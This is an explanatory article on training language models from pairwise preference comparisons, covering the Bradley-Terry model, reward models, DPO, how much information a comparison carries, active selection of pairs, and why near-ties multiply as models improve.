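# When pairwise preference feedback stops informing language model training, and methods that move to richer feedback

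## How language models are trained on pairwise comparisons

Pairwise preference training teaches a language model qualities that nobody can write as a formula, such as clarity or tact. A judge reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and adjust the model to produce more responses like the ones judges pick. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models in 2022 and for ChatGPT later that year.

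Developers train a language model on pairwise comparisons after two earlier stages. They first pretrain a network to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, over a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it on written example answers, so that it replies to an instruction instead of merely continuing the text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares preference training with a newer kind of training in which a program checks whether a math answer or a piece of code is correct. Developers still depend on somebody's judgment of which answer is better when no such check exists, as with most advice, explanation and conversation.

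### One prompt, two responses

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) use an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments on many different models, in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares the textbook's title. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL replies with only a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The judge prefers GPT-4's answer.

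That choice becomes the label, and the training data store the comparison as a triple of the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$. The triple doesn't record whether the judge cared about the right name, the caveat or the fuller sentence, or how long the decision took. Lambert points out that the preferred response only has to be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

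### The Bradley-Terry model and the reward model

Judges do not always agree, so anyone who wants to learn from their choices has to allow for chance. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on InstructGPT, report that their trained labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. The usual way to allow for this is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden quality score, its reward, and that a judge picks the higher-scoring response more reliably the further apart the two scores lie:

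$$P(\text{judge picks } y_w) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

The left side is the probability that a judge who sees prompt $x$ prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The term $r(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$ to $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The reward gap, $\Delta$, is the true difference between the two rewards. When the gap is 0, the judge picks each response half the time. The judge picks the better response 73 percent of the time when the gap is 1, 88 percent when it is 2, and 98 percent when it is 4.

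The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt leaves each predicted choice unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted all scores so that the answers their labelers had written averaged 0.

Nobody observes the rewards themselves. Developers estimate them with a reward model, which they usually build from a language model by removing the layer that predicts the next token and putting in its place a small layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing this loss:

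$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$\phi$ stands for the parameters of the reward model, $r_\phi$ for the scores it assigns, $D$ for the dataset of triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over that dataset. A pair has a loss of 0.69 when the reward model scores both responses equally. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training to reduce the loss therefore raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's.

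Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, then split each ranking into all its pairs, from 6 pairs for four responses to 36 for nine. The comparisons within a ranking overlap heavily, so when the researchers shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. To avoid this, they had to keep all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step. Because pairs can overlap this much, counting them can be a misleading way to judge a preference dataset.

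### From the reward model to the policy

The language model being trained is called the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, which is the probability it gives to each response $y$ to a prompt $x$. In classic RLHF, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the fine-tuned model from which this stage began. The reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those in its training data, so without the penalty the policy can drift toward text that the reward model wrongly scores highly. It can also end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

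Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model. Their derivation starts from the same goal, high reward minus the penalty for straying, and uses the fact that this goal has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference probability of each response, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Solving that equation for the reward gives

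$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho(y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\rho(y)$ is the probability of the response under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Computing $Z(x)$ would take a sum over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between them. It cancels. Putting what is left into the reward-model loss gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

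$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, and $\rho_\theta$ is the ratio $\rho$ at their current values. So $\rho_\theta(y_w)$ measures how much more likely the preferred response has become since training began, and $\rho_\theta(y_l)$ measures the same for the rejected one. The loss falls when $\rho_\theta(y_w)$ grows relative to $\rho_\theta(y_l)$.

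If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one, the expression inside the large parentheses is 0.14, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 53 percent. Small changes per token can produce much larger values, because the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For two responses of 200 tokens each, raising each token's probability by about 5 percent in the preferred response and lowering it by about 5 percent in the rejected one brings the expression to 2.

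That expression is the margin, the difference between the rewards that the model currently assigns to the preferred and rejected responses. With a separate reward model, the margin is the difference between its two scores. Unlike the reward gap, which is a property of the responses and stays fixed, the margin changes during training, and its size determines how strongly a pair still affects the parameters.

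Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO-based training at controlling sentiment, summarizing and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lambert recommends DPO as the starting point for most practitioners, mainly because it is simple to run. He also reports a common view that reinforcement learning can achieve better results, in part because plain DPO learns from a fixed set of responses that earlier or different models wrote.

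### Why comparisons became the usual format

Language models are trained on comparisons mainly because judging an answer is easier than writing one. Few people could write an excellent answer to a question about contract law, but many more can tell which of two answers is clearer or more complete. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) adds that a system trained on demonstrations struggles to outperform the people who gave them, and that people often do not demonstrate the behavior they would want from a machine. A judge can give useful feedback without being able to perform the task at close to the best possible level.

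Numerical ratings are also easy to give, but raters need to use the scale the same way. A 4 out of 5 is hard to interpret without knowing who gave it and what else that person had seen that day. A lenient rater who adds a point to everything distorts a pool of ratings but doesn't affect a comparison, because the extra point raises both responses equally.

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the pairwise comparison format to two research groups that in 2011 independently proposed training agents on qualitative preferences between behaviors. Years later, researchers applied the idea to large language models, using it for summarization and then for general assistants. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert calls the pairwise comparison "a convention, not a law" and lists thumbs-up buttons, labels on single tokens and written criticism among the alternatives. Developers often collect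 more detail than they use. Anthropic's early interface, for example, let people mark on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one response, but the training reduced each mark to a win or loss.

### The loop that produces the next pairs

A preference dataset ages as soon as the policy improves. The first reward model has seen only responses from the initial policy, most of them mediocre, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical survey, notes that its scores can come apart from human preferences at the high end of the scale, which is where a better policy spends its time. The standard answer is to collect again. One round goes as follows:

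1. The current policy, or a pair of related policies, writes two responses to each of a batch of prompts.
2. Judges pick the better response in each pair.
3. Developers add the new pairs to the old ones.
4. They retrain the reward model on the enlarged dataset and then the policy against it, or update the policy directly with a loss such as DPO's.
5. The updated policy writes the responses for the next round.

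Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran this loop at Anthropic roughly every week. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with the newest models and chose between two responses at every turn. The team reports that new rounds added responses at the upper end of the quality range, though it measured quality with its own preference models. Better evidence comes from the crowdworkers, who clearly preferred the models that had gone through the loop. The researchers also ran a controlled experiment with dataset size fixed, to separate the value of fresh pairs from the value of more pairs.

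Meta's Llama 2 team worked at a similar pace. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a theoretical study of the loop, the team began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept using them throughout. Ouyang and colleagues describe the loop as possible but barely used it for InstructGPT, and most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), which set out to make an open recipe for repeated collection, credits fresh data with exploring more of the space of prompts and responses and keeping the training data close to what the policy currently generates.

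Preference data is expensive. Lambert describes a typical small contract with a data vendor as costing about $500,000 for six weeks of weekly batches, with much of the early data thrown away.

Each successful round of the loop also leaves judges with fewer easy comparisons in the next. In an early round, they may compare a correct answer with a false one, as in the South African example. Some rounds later, the policy has learned to get the name right and add the caveat, so its two responses may differ only in phrasing.

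### Human and AI judges

In many pipelines, another language model now judges the responses. Anthropic established this approach in 2022 with Constitutional AI. A model receives a prompt, two responses and a written principle, and picks the response that better fits the principle. Its choice is then used in training exactly as a human label would be. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for DPO and similar methods are now made by having a strong model judge other models' outputs.

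Cost explains much of this. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while an AI preference costs less than a cent. Human labels are noisy but less biased than AI labels, which are more consistent but share systematic biases, such as toward longer answers or text that resembles the judge's own. Collecting more labels averages out the noise but doesn't remove a bias that every label shares. The leading labs haven't made public how they divide the work between people and models, though Lambert reports that the industry still regards good human data as a competitive advantage.

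Some developers now build pairs in which one response is almost certainly better. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both released in 2025, the preferred responses came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family. Proponents call this approach delta learning and argue that the contrast between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them. This conflicts somewhat with the argument for using fresh responses from the current policy, but both practices have produced strong models.

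### Where comparisons run short

These training methods accept any labeled pair, even if the label provides little information. When two responses are almost equally good (a near-tie), a single choice between them is weak evidence of which is better. When the model already scores the preferred response far above the rejected one, the margin is saturated, and further training on the pair changes the model very little. Annotators who contradict one another, or themselves, produce labels that no single reward function can satisfy. Comparisons are also ordinal, meaning they give the order of two responses but not the distance between them, so some facts about quality can't be recovered from any number of comparisons.

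## How much a single comparison can tell

The value of a comparison depends on the question it is meant to answer. Near-ties are the most informative pairs for measuring the reward gap, but a judge's choice between two nearly tied responses is very weak evidence of which is better. How much a comparison changes a policy during DPO training depends instead on the policy's current margin and on how much the two responses differ.

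### Estimating the reward gap

Imagine that many judges compare the same two responses, and a developer wants to estimate the reward gap $\Delta$ from their choices. Fisher information measures how precisely one observation lets the developer estimate an unknown quantity like this. To derive it, let $c$ be 1 if a judge picks the better response and 0 otherwise, and let $p = \sigma(\Delta)$ be the chance of a 1. The log-probability of the choice is

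$$\log P(c) = c \log p + (1-c)\log(1-p)$$

The slope of this expression with respect to $\Delta$ works out to $c - p$. It is positive when the judge picks the better response, which is evidence for a larger gap, and negative otherwise. The slope averages zero over many choices, and the Fisher information is the average of its square:

$$I(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(c-p)^2\big] = p(1-p)$$

This is the variance of a biased coin flip. It peaks at 0.25 when the responses are tied and falls to about 0.0066, about 38 times less, at a gap of 5. It falls because the judge's choices hardly change once the gap is large. Moving from a gap of 0 to 1 raises the chance of picking the better response from 50 to 73 percent, while moving from 5 to 6 raises it only from 99.3 to 99.8 percent.

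Information adds up over independent comparisons, so the standard error of the estimated gap is about $1/\sqrt{n\,I(\Delta)}$ after $n$ of them. A hundred comparisons of tied responses give a standard error of 0.2. The same precision takes about 3,800 comparisons at a gap of 5, and the number keeps growing exponentially with the gap. Liu, Shi and Sun describe this theory as the basis for confidence intervals on rewards but warn that it fits language models imperfectly. Classical ranking problems have a fixed set of items, whereas here the policy keeps generating new responses and developers choose later comparisons based on earlier ones.

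### Deciding which response is better

Often the developer only needs to know which response is better, and then a tie is the worst case. With $n$ comparisons, a 95 percent confidence interval for $p$ extends about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ to either side of the observed share. To exclude one half, it needs

$$n > \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{(p-\tfrac12)^2} \approx \frac{15.4}{\Delta^2}$$

The approximation holds for small gaps, where $p(1-p)$ is about one quarter and $p - \tfrac12$ is about $\Delta/4$. Halving the gap quadruples the number of comparisons needed. A gap of 1 takes about 15 comparisons, and a gap of 0.1 takes about 1,500.

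| Reward gap | Chance of picking the better response | Fisher information | Comparisons to estimate the gap (standard error 0.2) | Comparisons to tell which is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 100 | No number is enough |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.249 | 100 | About 1,500 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 106 | About 60 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 127 | About 15 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 238 | A handful |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | About 3,800 | A handful |

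These counts assume independent judgments. The figures in the last column are also optimistic, because with exactly that many comparisons the interval excludes 50 percent only about half the time. A developer who wants an 80 percent chance of excluding it needs roughly twice as many.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) addresses this problem with a method for choosing which pairs to label. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for the reward gap of every pair. A pair whose interval lies entirely above zero needs no more labels, even if the interval is wide, because its order is already clear, but a pair with a narrow interval that straddles zero still needs them. Standard experimental designs use only the widths, so they can keep requesting labels for pairs whose order is clear. Zhao and Jun instead divide the width by the size of the gap, which directs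 more of the labeling to near-ties. They report that this improved sample efficiency on both real and synthetic preference data.

Whether near-ties deserve that budget depends on how much a wrong ordering matters. Zhao and Jun want every pair in the right order, and they count an error at a gap of 0.1 the same as an error at a gap of 3. Some earlier studies instead measured how much reward a system loses by choosing the wrong response, so an error at a gap of 0.1 loses only 0.1. Zhao and Jun object that a reward model could identify the best of three responses and still rank the other two in the wrong order. This objection is fair for a reward model that has to rank many responses, but weaker when a policy has written two good answers and either would do.

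### Updating the policy

DPO does not estimate the gap or test which response is better, but adjusts the policy directly. Write $m$ for the current margin, so that the loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$. The reference policy stays fixed and drops out when one differentiates, which leaves this change for each step of training, up to the learning rate:

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}_{\text{coefficient}} \; \times \; \underbrace{\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]}_{\text{direction}}$$

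The coefficient is $\beta$ times the probability that the policy gives to the opposite label. It equals $0.5\beta$ at a margin of 0, $0.12\beta$ at 2 and $0.0067\beta$ at 5, so the step at a saturated margin of 5 is about 75 times smaller than at 0. At a margin of $-2$, where the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order, the coefficient rises to $0.88\beta$.

The direction is the difference between two gradients, one for increasing the probability of each response. When the responses are similar, this difference is small even if the coefficient is large. If two answers share their first 150 tokens, for example, those tokens contribute identical terms to both gradients. These cancel, so only the text from the first differing token onward affects the step.

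A near-tie can still produce a large step if the two responses use very different words, but such steps may cancel out over many labels. If judges would pick response A with probability $p$, and the policy predicts that choice with probability $q$, the average step is $\beta(p-q)$ times the direction toward A. When judges are evenly split and the policy's margin is 0, $p$ and $q$ are both one half, so the average step is zero. Each label still moves the parameters, but it is equally likely to move them toward A or away from it.

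*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses the direction to choose pairs. The method computes a gradient for each response, compresses it to 8,192 numbers and rescales it because its raw size varies with the length of the response. It then selects pairs whose two gradients differ a lot, in ways that earlier selections did not cover. In the experiments, it picked 50 of 3,000 candidate pairs in each round. On summarization and long-form question answering, with three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, it generally led to responses with higher average reward than random selection or two rival rules did. However, the researchers used a reward model both to label the pairs and to score the results, so the experiments do not show that people would prefer the responses.

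One rival rule, which Muldrew and colleagues proposed in 2024, favors pairs with large differences in estimated reward. It did well in the first round on Llama-2 and poorly later. Lin and colleagues suggest that early on, when the estimates are poor, the policy ranks many of these pairs the wrong way and the labels correct them, whereas later it already ranks most of them correctly by a wide margin and the labels contribute little. The DPO coefficient is likewise large for pairs ranked the wrong way and small for pairs ranked correctly by a wide margin.

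*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of rule more widely, with models of up to 7 billion parameters and several different judges. The rule did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. It did help with Gemma-2B, a small model whose scores on standard benchmarks sometimes collapsed under random selection. Oh and colleagues argue that random pairs work well because a pretrained model's own responses are already varied enough. That may be right, but their experiments cover only one rule, and the pairs it selects have tiny coefficients whenever the judge agrees with the policy.

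### Choosing pairs by Fisher information

A reward model has to estimate many parameters at once, so a pair can be informative about some of them and useless for others. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, and $d_i$ is the list of feature differences between the two responses in pair $i$. The Fisher information about the weights is then a matrix:

$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^{\top}$$

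The information from a pair is the product of two factors, one that is largest at a tie and one that grows with the difference between the responses. Often one factor falls as the other rises. If there is a single feature with a true weight of 1, the feature difference $d$ equals the reward gap, and the information about the weight is $d^2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that judges pick the better response. The information is 0.0025 at a difference of 0.1, 0.20 at 1 and 0.17 at 5. It peaks at about 0.44, at a difference of 2.4, where judges pick the better response 92 percent of the time. A tie is informative only if the responses differ substantially and their strengths cancel out, for example when one is more accurate and the other is easier to follow.

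In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) use this matrix to decide which pairs to label. They treat the last layer of a neural reward model as the weights and the inputs to that layer as the features. Their rule, D-optimal design, selects the batch of pairs whose information matrix has the largest determinant. With two features, two tied pairs that differ by 1 in the same feature give a determinant of 0, because they leave the other weight unknown. If one pair differs by 1 in the first feature and the other pair by 1 in the second, the determinant is 0.0625. The rule therefore favors a varied batch over many copies of the most informative pair. A second version also counts the information from pairs that judges have already labeled.

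The researchers compared eight selection rules, using responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In each round, they used a rule to select from 20,000 candidate pairs, labeled the selected pairs with an existing reward model, and retrained their own reward model from scratch. They then measured how well the new model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good its top choice was. Reward models trained with the two D-optimal rules learned the most from a given number of labels and varied least between runs. These rules beat entropy sampling, a popular rule that picks the pairs with predicted probabilities closest to one half, so choosing apparent ties was not enough. Small batches with frequent retraining also improved results for the D-optimal rules.

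Comparing responses to different prompts improved efficiency for every rule, especially entropy sampling. This is probably because two responses to different prompts differ in more features, so comparing them when a tie is predicted gives more information about the weights.

The design depends on the model's own estimates of $p$, which are least reliable when the model has seen few labels. It also treats a deep network as a linear model over its last layer, and Liu, Shi and Sun note that nobody has fully studied how good such approximations are. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs features that are already informative. Reward models replaced human annotators throughout, so the results show that the design can recover an existing reward function from few labels, which is easier than learning from people who disagree.

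### Choosing pairs by unresolved trade-offs

A reward model can be uncertain which of two responses a user prefers even when the user's earlier choices already determine the answer. In *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) present MPG-DPO, a method that aims to avoid asking users about such pairs. It scores responses on correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning quality, then uses past comparisons to infer which trade-offs among these the user accepts.

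Suppose, as a simplified example, that responses differ only in accuracy and clarity. A user once preferred a response that gained 0.4 in accuracy and lost 0.2 in clarity, so accuracy must matter at least half as much to that user as clarity. Another time, the user gave up 0.1 in accuracy for 0.4 in clarity, so accuracy matters at most four times as much. If a new response is 0.3 more accurate and 0.1 less clear than its rival, it wins under every weighting in that range, and the method discards the rival without asking anyone. If it is instead 0.2 more accurate and 0.3 less clear, it wins only when accuracy matters more than 1.5 times as much as clarity. The earlier choices don't settle whether it does, so it is worth asking the user to compare the two responses.

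In the full method, the policy writes eight responses to a prompt, and a simple regression model predicts five scores for each, with confidence bounds. The algorithm removes any response that another one confidently beats under all the remaining weightings. From the rest, it chooses the pair with the strongest conflict, where some weightings clearly favor one response and others clearly favor the other. The judge's choice narrows the range of weightings and serves as a DPO label. Past choices can be mistaken, so the algorithm ignores a new choice that strongly contradicts all the earlier ones.

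With Qwen2.5-7B and the same number of judgments, MPG-DPO won 60.7 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following that adjusts for response length, compared with 59.0 percent for ordinary online DPO. On the harder Arena-Hard, it won 56.0 percent compared with 54.7. The extra scores do not account for the whole gain, since other methods given the same scores reached at most 59.4 percent on AlpacaEval 2. Both steps of the selection seem necessary, because the win rate fell to about 59 percent when the researchers stopped removing beaten responses, and again when they removed them but picked at random from the rest. The largest-difference rule that Oh and colleagues had tested reached 59.1 percent, almost the same as ordinary online DPO.

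The evidence for personalization is weaker. Zhang and colleagues had an AI model, Kimi-K3, play the user, and the same model wrote the rubrics for the five scores. The scores may therefore fit the model's preferences better than a person's, a possibility the researchers raise when they explain why more dimensions helped. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the judge instead, MPG-DPO scored 57.0 percent on AlpacaEval 2 against 56.9 for the best alternative, a difference well within the variation between runs.

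### Reward gaps and connectivity

The value of a pair also depends on the rest of the dataset. Suppose judges have compared response A with B and C with D, but have never compared A or B with C or D. Adding 10 points to the scores of both C and D would leave every prediction about the labeled pairs unchanged, but could reverse the ranking of A and C. A single comparison between A and C would help settle their order, which more labels on the same two pairs could not do.

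Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, make this idea precise with a quantity they call connectivity:

$$\lambda = \min_{f,g}\; \frac{\text{average of } \big[(f(y)-f(y')) - (g(y)-g(y'))\big]^2 \text{ over the compared pairs}}{\text{variance of } f-g \text{ over the test responses}}$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are any two different reward functions that the model could learn. Connectivity is low when two functions agree almost perfectly about the compared pairs but differ on the responses that matter later. The researchers prove that, for any threshold $k$, the share of test pairs a reward model orders correctly is at least

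$$\text{share of pairs with a reward gap of at least } k \; - \; \frac{D \cdot C}{k^2 \lambda}$$

where $D$ is a constant and $C$ grows with the complexity of the model and shrinks with more data. Large gaps and high connectivity both raise this guarantee. The gap enters as a square, as it did when the goal was to decide which of two responses is better.

Their experiments with artificial data support both parts. The team stretched a known reward function to widen its smallest gaps without changing the order of the responses. A model learned the stretched version more accurately from few comparisons, but the advantage narrowed with more data. In a second experiment, they varied how good the rejected responses were. Making these responses extremely bad or extremely good lowered both connectivity and accuracy. However, raising connectivity only helped when the reward gaps were large enough.

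The researchers also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. Models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which both contain many safety comparisons, reached 74.0 and 74.8 percent accuracy. SHP had smaller margins but much higher connectivity to the test data, and its model reached 78.4 percent. UltraFeedback's own training pairs had the largest margins and the second-highest connectivity, and their model reached 82.2 percent. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of margin and connectivity, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of being tested on data from the same dataset. PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity.

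Large gaps help in these results because the test counts correct orderings, and small errors in the estimated reward rarely reverse a large gap. But the results don't justify filling a dataset with one-sided comparisons, because pairs with extremely bad rejected responses had low connectivity and teach a model little about ranking good responses against one another.

### Uncertainty and noise

A reward model may predict a 50 percent chance for a pair because its training data contained nothing similar, or because thousands of labels have shown that judges are evenly split. More labels will help in the first case and hardly at all in the second. Entropy sampling scores the two pairs equally because it uses only the prediction. The version of D-optimal design that counts past labels and the rule in *ActiveDPO* can both distinguish them, because they give less weight to differences that earlier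 pairs already cover.

When judges are equally likely to choose either response in a pair, the estimated probability that a judge prefers one of them has a standard error of 5 percentage points after 100 labels and half a point after 10,000. Collecting more labels reduces this error further, but the next judge's choice remains just as unpredictable.

A more reliable annotator can reduce the noise in each comparison. Liu, Shi and Sun describe models that multiply the reward gap by a number representing each annotator's reliability. Doubling that number makes a gap of 0.5 as easy to judge as a gap of 1 was before, which reduces the comparisons needed to tell which response is better from about 60 to about 15. Greater reliability doesn't help when the two rewards are exactly equal, because the multiplied gap is still zero.

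Some errors remain because the Bradley-Terry model is wrong about how judges choose. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with two sets of artificial preferences, one that followed the model and one that did not, and increased the number of comparisons from 128 to about 131,000. When the preferences followed the model, the average error in predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. In the other set it fell only from 10.2 to 6.6, although the learned rewards kept approaching the best fit a Bradley-Terry model allows.

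The researchers also show that the Bradley-Terry model fits when the preferred and rejected responses come from two sources that are independent given the prompt. A developer who creates the preferred response by editing the rejected one breaks this condition, and if the violation is strong, the model may not fit the data.

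## Near-ties and why they multiply as a model improves

For Llama 2, Meta had annotators write a prompt, choose between two responses from different versions of the model, and rate their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *LLAMA 2*). They made 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 in the first week to 249,356 in the last. Over that time, the share of pairs rated negligibly better/unsure rose sharply, and the share rated significantly better fell. Touvron and colleagues explain that as the models improved, annotators more often had to choose between two equally good answers.

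Better models may not explain the whole trend, because other things changed at the same time. Meta told annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to more complex ones, and the average example, including the earlier conversation, grew from 547 tokens to 1,008. Long, difficult material can be hard to judge even when one response is better. But harder prompts also give a model more chances to fail, which should widen some gaps in quality between responses.

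Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Both predicted the annotators' choices well when the preference was strong, and barely better than chance when it was negligible:

| Annotator's rating of the chosen response | Accuracy of the helpfulness model | Accuracy of the safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
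| Negligibly better/unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

If the helpfulness model always scored the better response higher, its only errors would come from annotators picking the worse one. Annotators would then have picked the better response 54.7 percent of the time in the lowest category, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.19. At that gap, it takes about 430 comparisons to tell which response is better, and Meta usually had only one per pair.

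Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model. They also found that additional data was still making the reward models more accurate at the end of the project, so new batches were still useful even as the share of near-ties grew.

### Why the gap narrows

The simplest cause is a ceiling on quality. Suppose a policy gets a fact right with probability $q$ and writes two independent responses. The chance that exactly one of them is right is $2q(1-q)$, which is 50 percent when $q$ is 0.5, 18 percent at 0.9 and 2 percent at 0.99. In all other pairs, both responses are right or both are wrong, and the judge has to choose between them for some other reason.

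Improvement doesn't always narrow the gap in reward between two responses. If rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the optimal policy in the derivation of DPO raises the mean reward by $s^2/\beta$ and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so two random responses differ by as much on average as before. The gap narrows if rewards approach a maximum, or if training makes the policy's responses less varied.

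Developers can widen the gap again by generating many responses and pairing the best with the worst. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) reports that the developers of Qwen2 did this with a reward model as the judge. The number of responses needed grows quickly as the spread in quality shrinks. If response quality follows a bell curve, two random responses differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, the best and worst of five by 2.33, and the best and worst of 50 by 4.50. Developers therefore need about five responses instead of two to keep the same gap when the spread halves, and about 50 when it halves again. These figures also assume that the judge can identify the best and worst responses, which becomes harder as the responses become more alike.

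### Reward models on later batches

If near-ties multiply, reward models should predict later batches less accurately. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of this from Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built 15 versions of its chat model and kept retraining the reward model on new preference data. In one kind of data, annotators chatted with a character and compared two responses at each turn. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 60.8 percent of the choices in that month's batch, but only 50.3, 50.0 and 51.3 percent in the October, November and December batches.

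A growing share of near-ties could produce such a drop. With the helpfulness accuracies from Llama 2, the reward model would average 67.7 percent on a batch where half the pairs were labeled "significantly better" and half "negligibly better." If three quarters were labeled "negligibly better," the average would fall to 61.2 percent, although the reward model would be no worse.

But accuracy recovered after retraining. The November reward model scored 54.6 percent on the December batch, while the next one, whose training data included that batch, scored 66.9 percent. If the test pairs stayed out of training, near-ties cannot explain this recovery, because more training does not help a model predict random labels. A shift in the data can explain it, since the older reward model had not learned from conversations like the new ones. Nie and colleagues also suspect such a shift, or a harder task,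 because live conversations keep changing. After each successive retraining, accuracy on the newest batch was 60.8, 64.4, 62.8 and 66.9 percent. The later batches therefore do not appear harder to learn, although each reward model also had more training data than the last.

Near-ties can still hide progress in a reward model. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in a set drawn from real user conversations, then trained a reward model on the pairs where all three agreed. Its accuracy stayed at 59.0 percent when measured against one randomly chosen annotator's label per pair, but rose from 66.8 to 70.9 percent on pairs with unanimous labels. Three annotators choosing at random would agree a quarter of the time, so the unanimous set probably still contained some ties, but far fewer. A model trained on one random label per pair reached 71.0 percent on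 the same unanimous set, so the noisy labels harmed the measurement much more than the training.

### The argument that the training signal vanishes

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argue that near-ties can eventually stop DPO training. They study self-rewarding training, in which a language model writes several responses to a prompt and scores each one on a five-point scale. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair for DPO, and the updated model repeats the process. Because the same model writes both responses, the rejected responses improve along with the preferred ones.

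Their argument concerns the direction in the DPO gradient, the difference between the gradients for the two responses. Let $h_w$ and $h_l$ be the model's internal representations of the preferred and the rejected response, each a long list of numbers. If the gradient changes smoothly with the representation, then

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big\| \;\le\; C\,\|h_w - h_l\|$$

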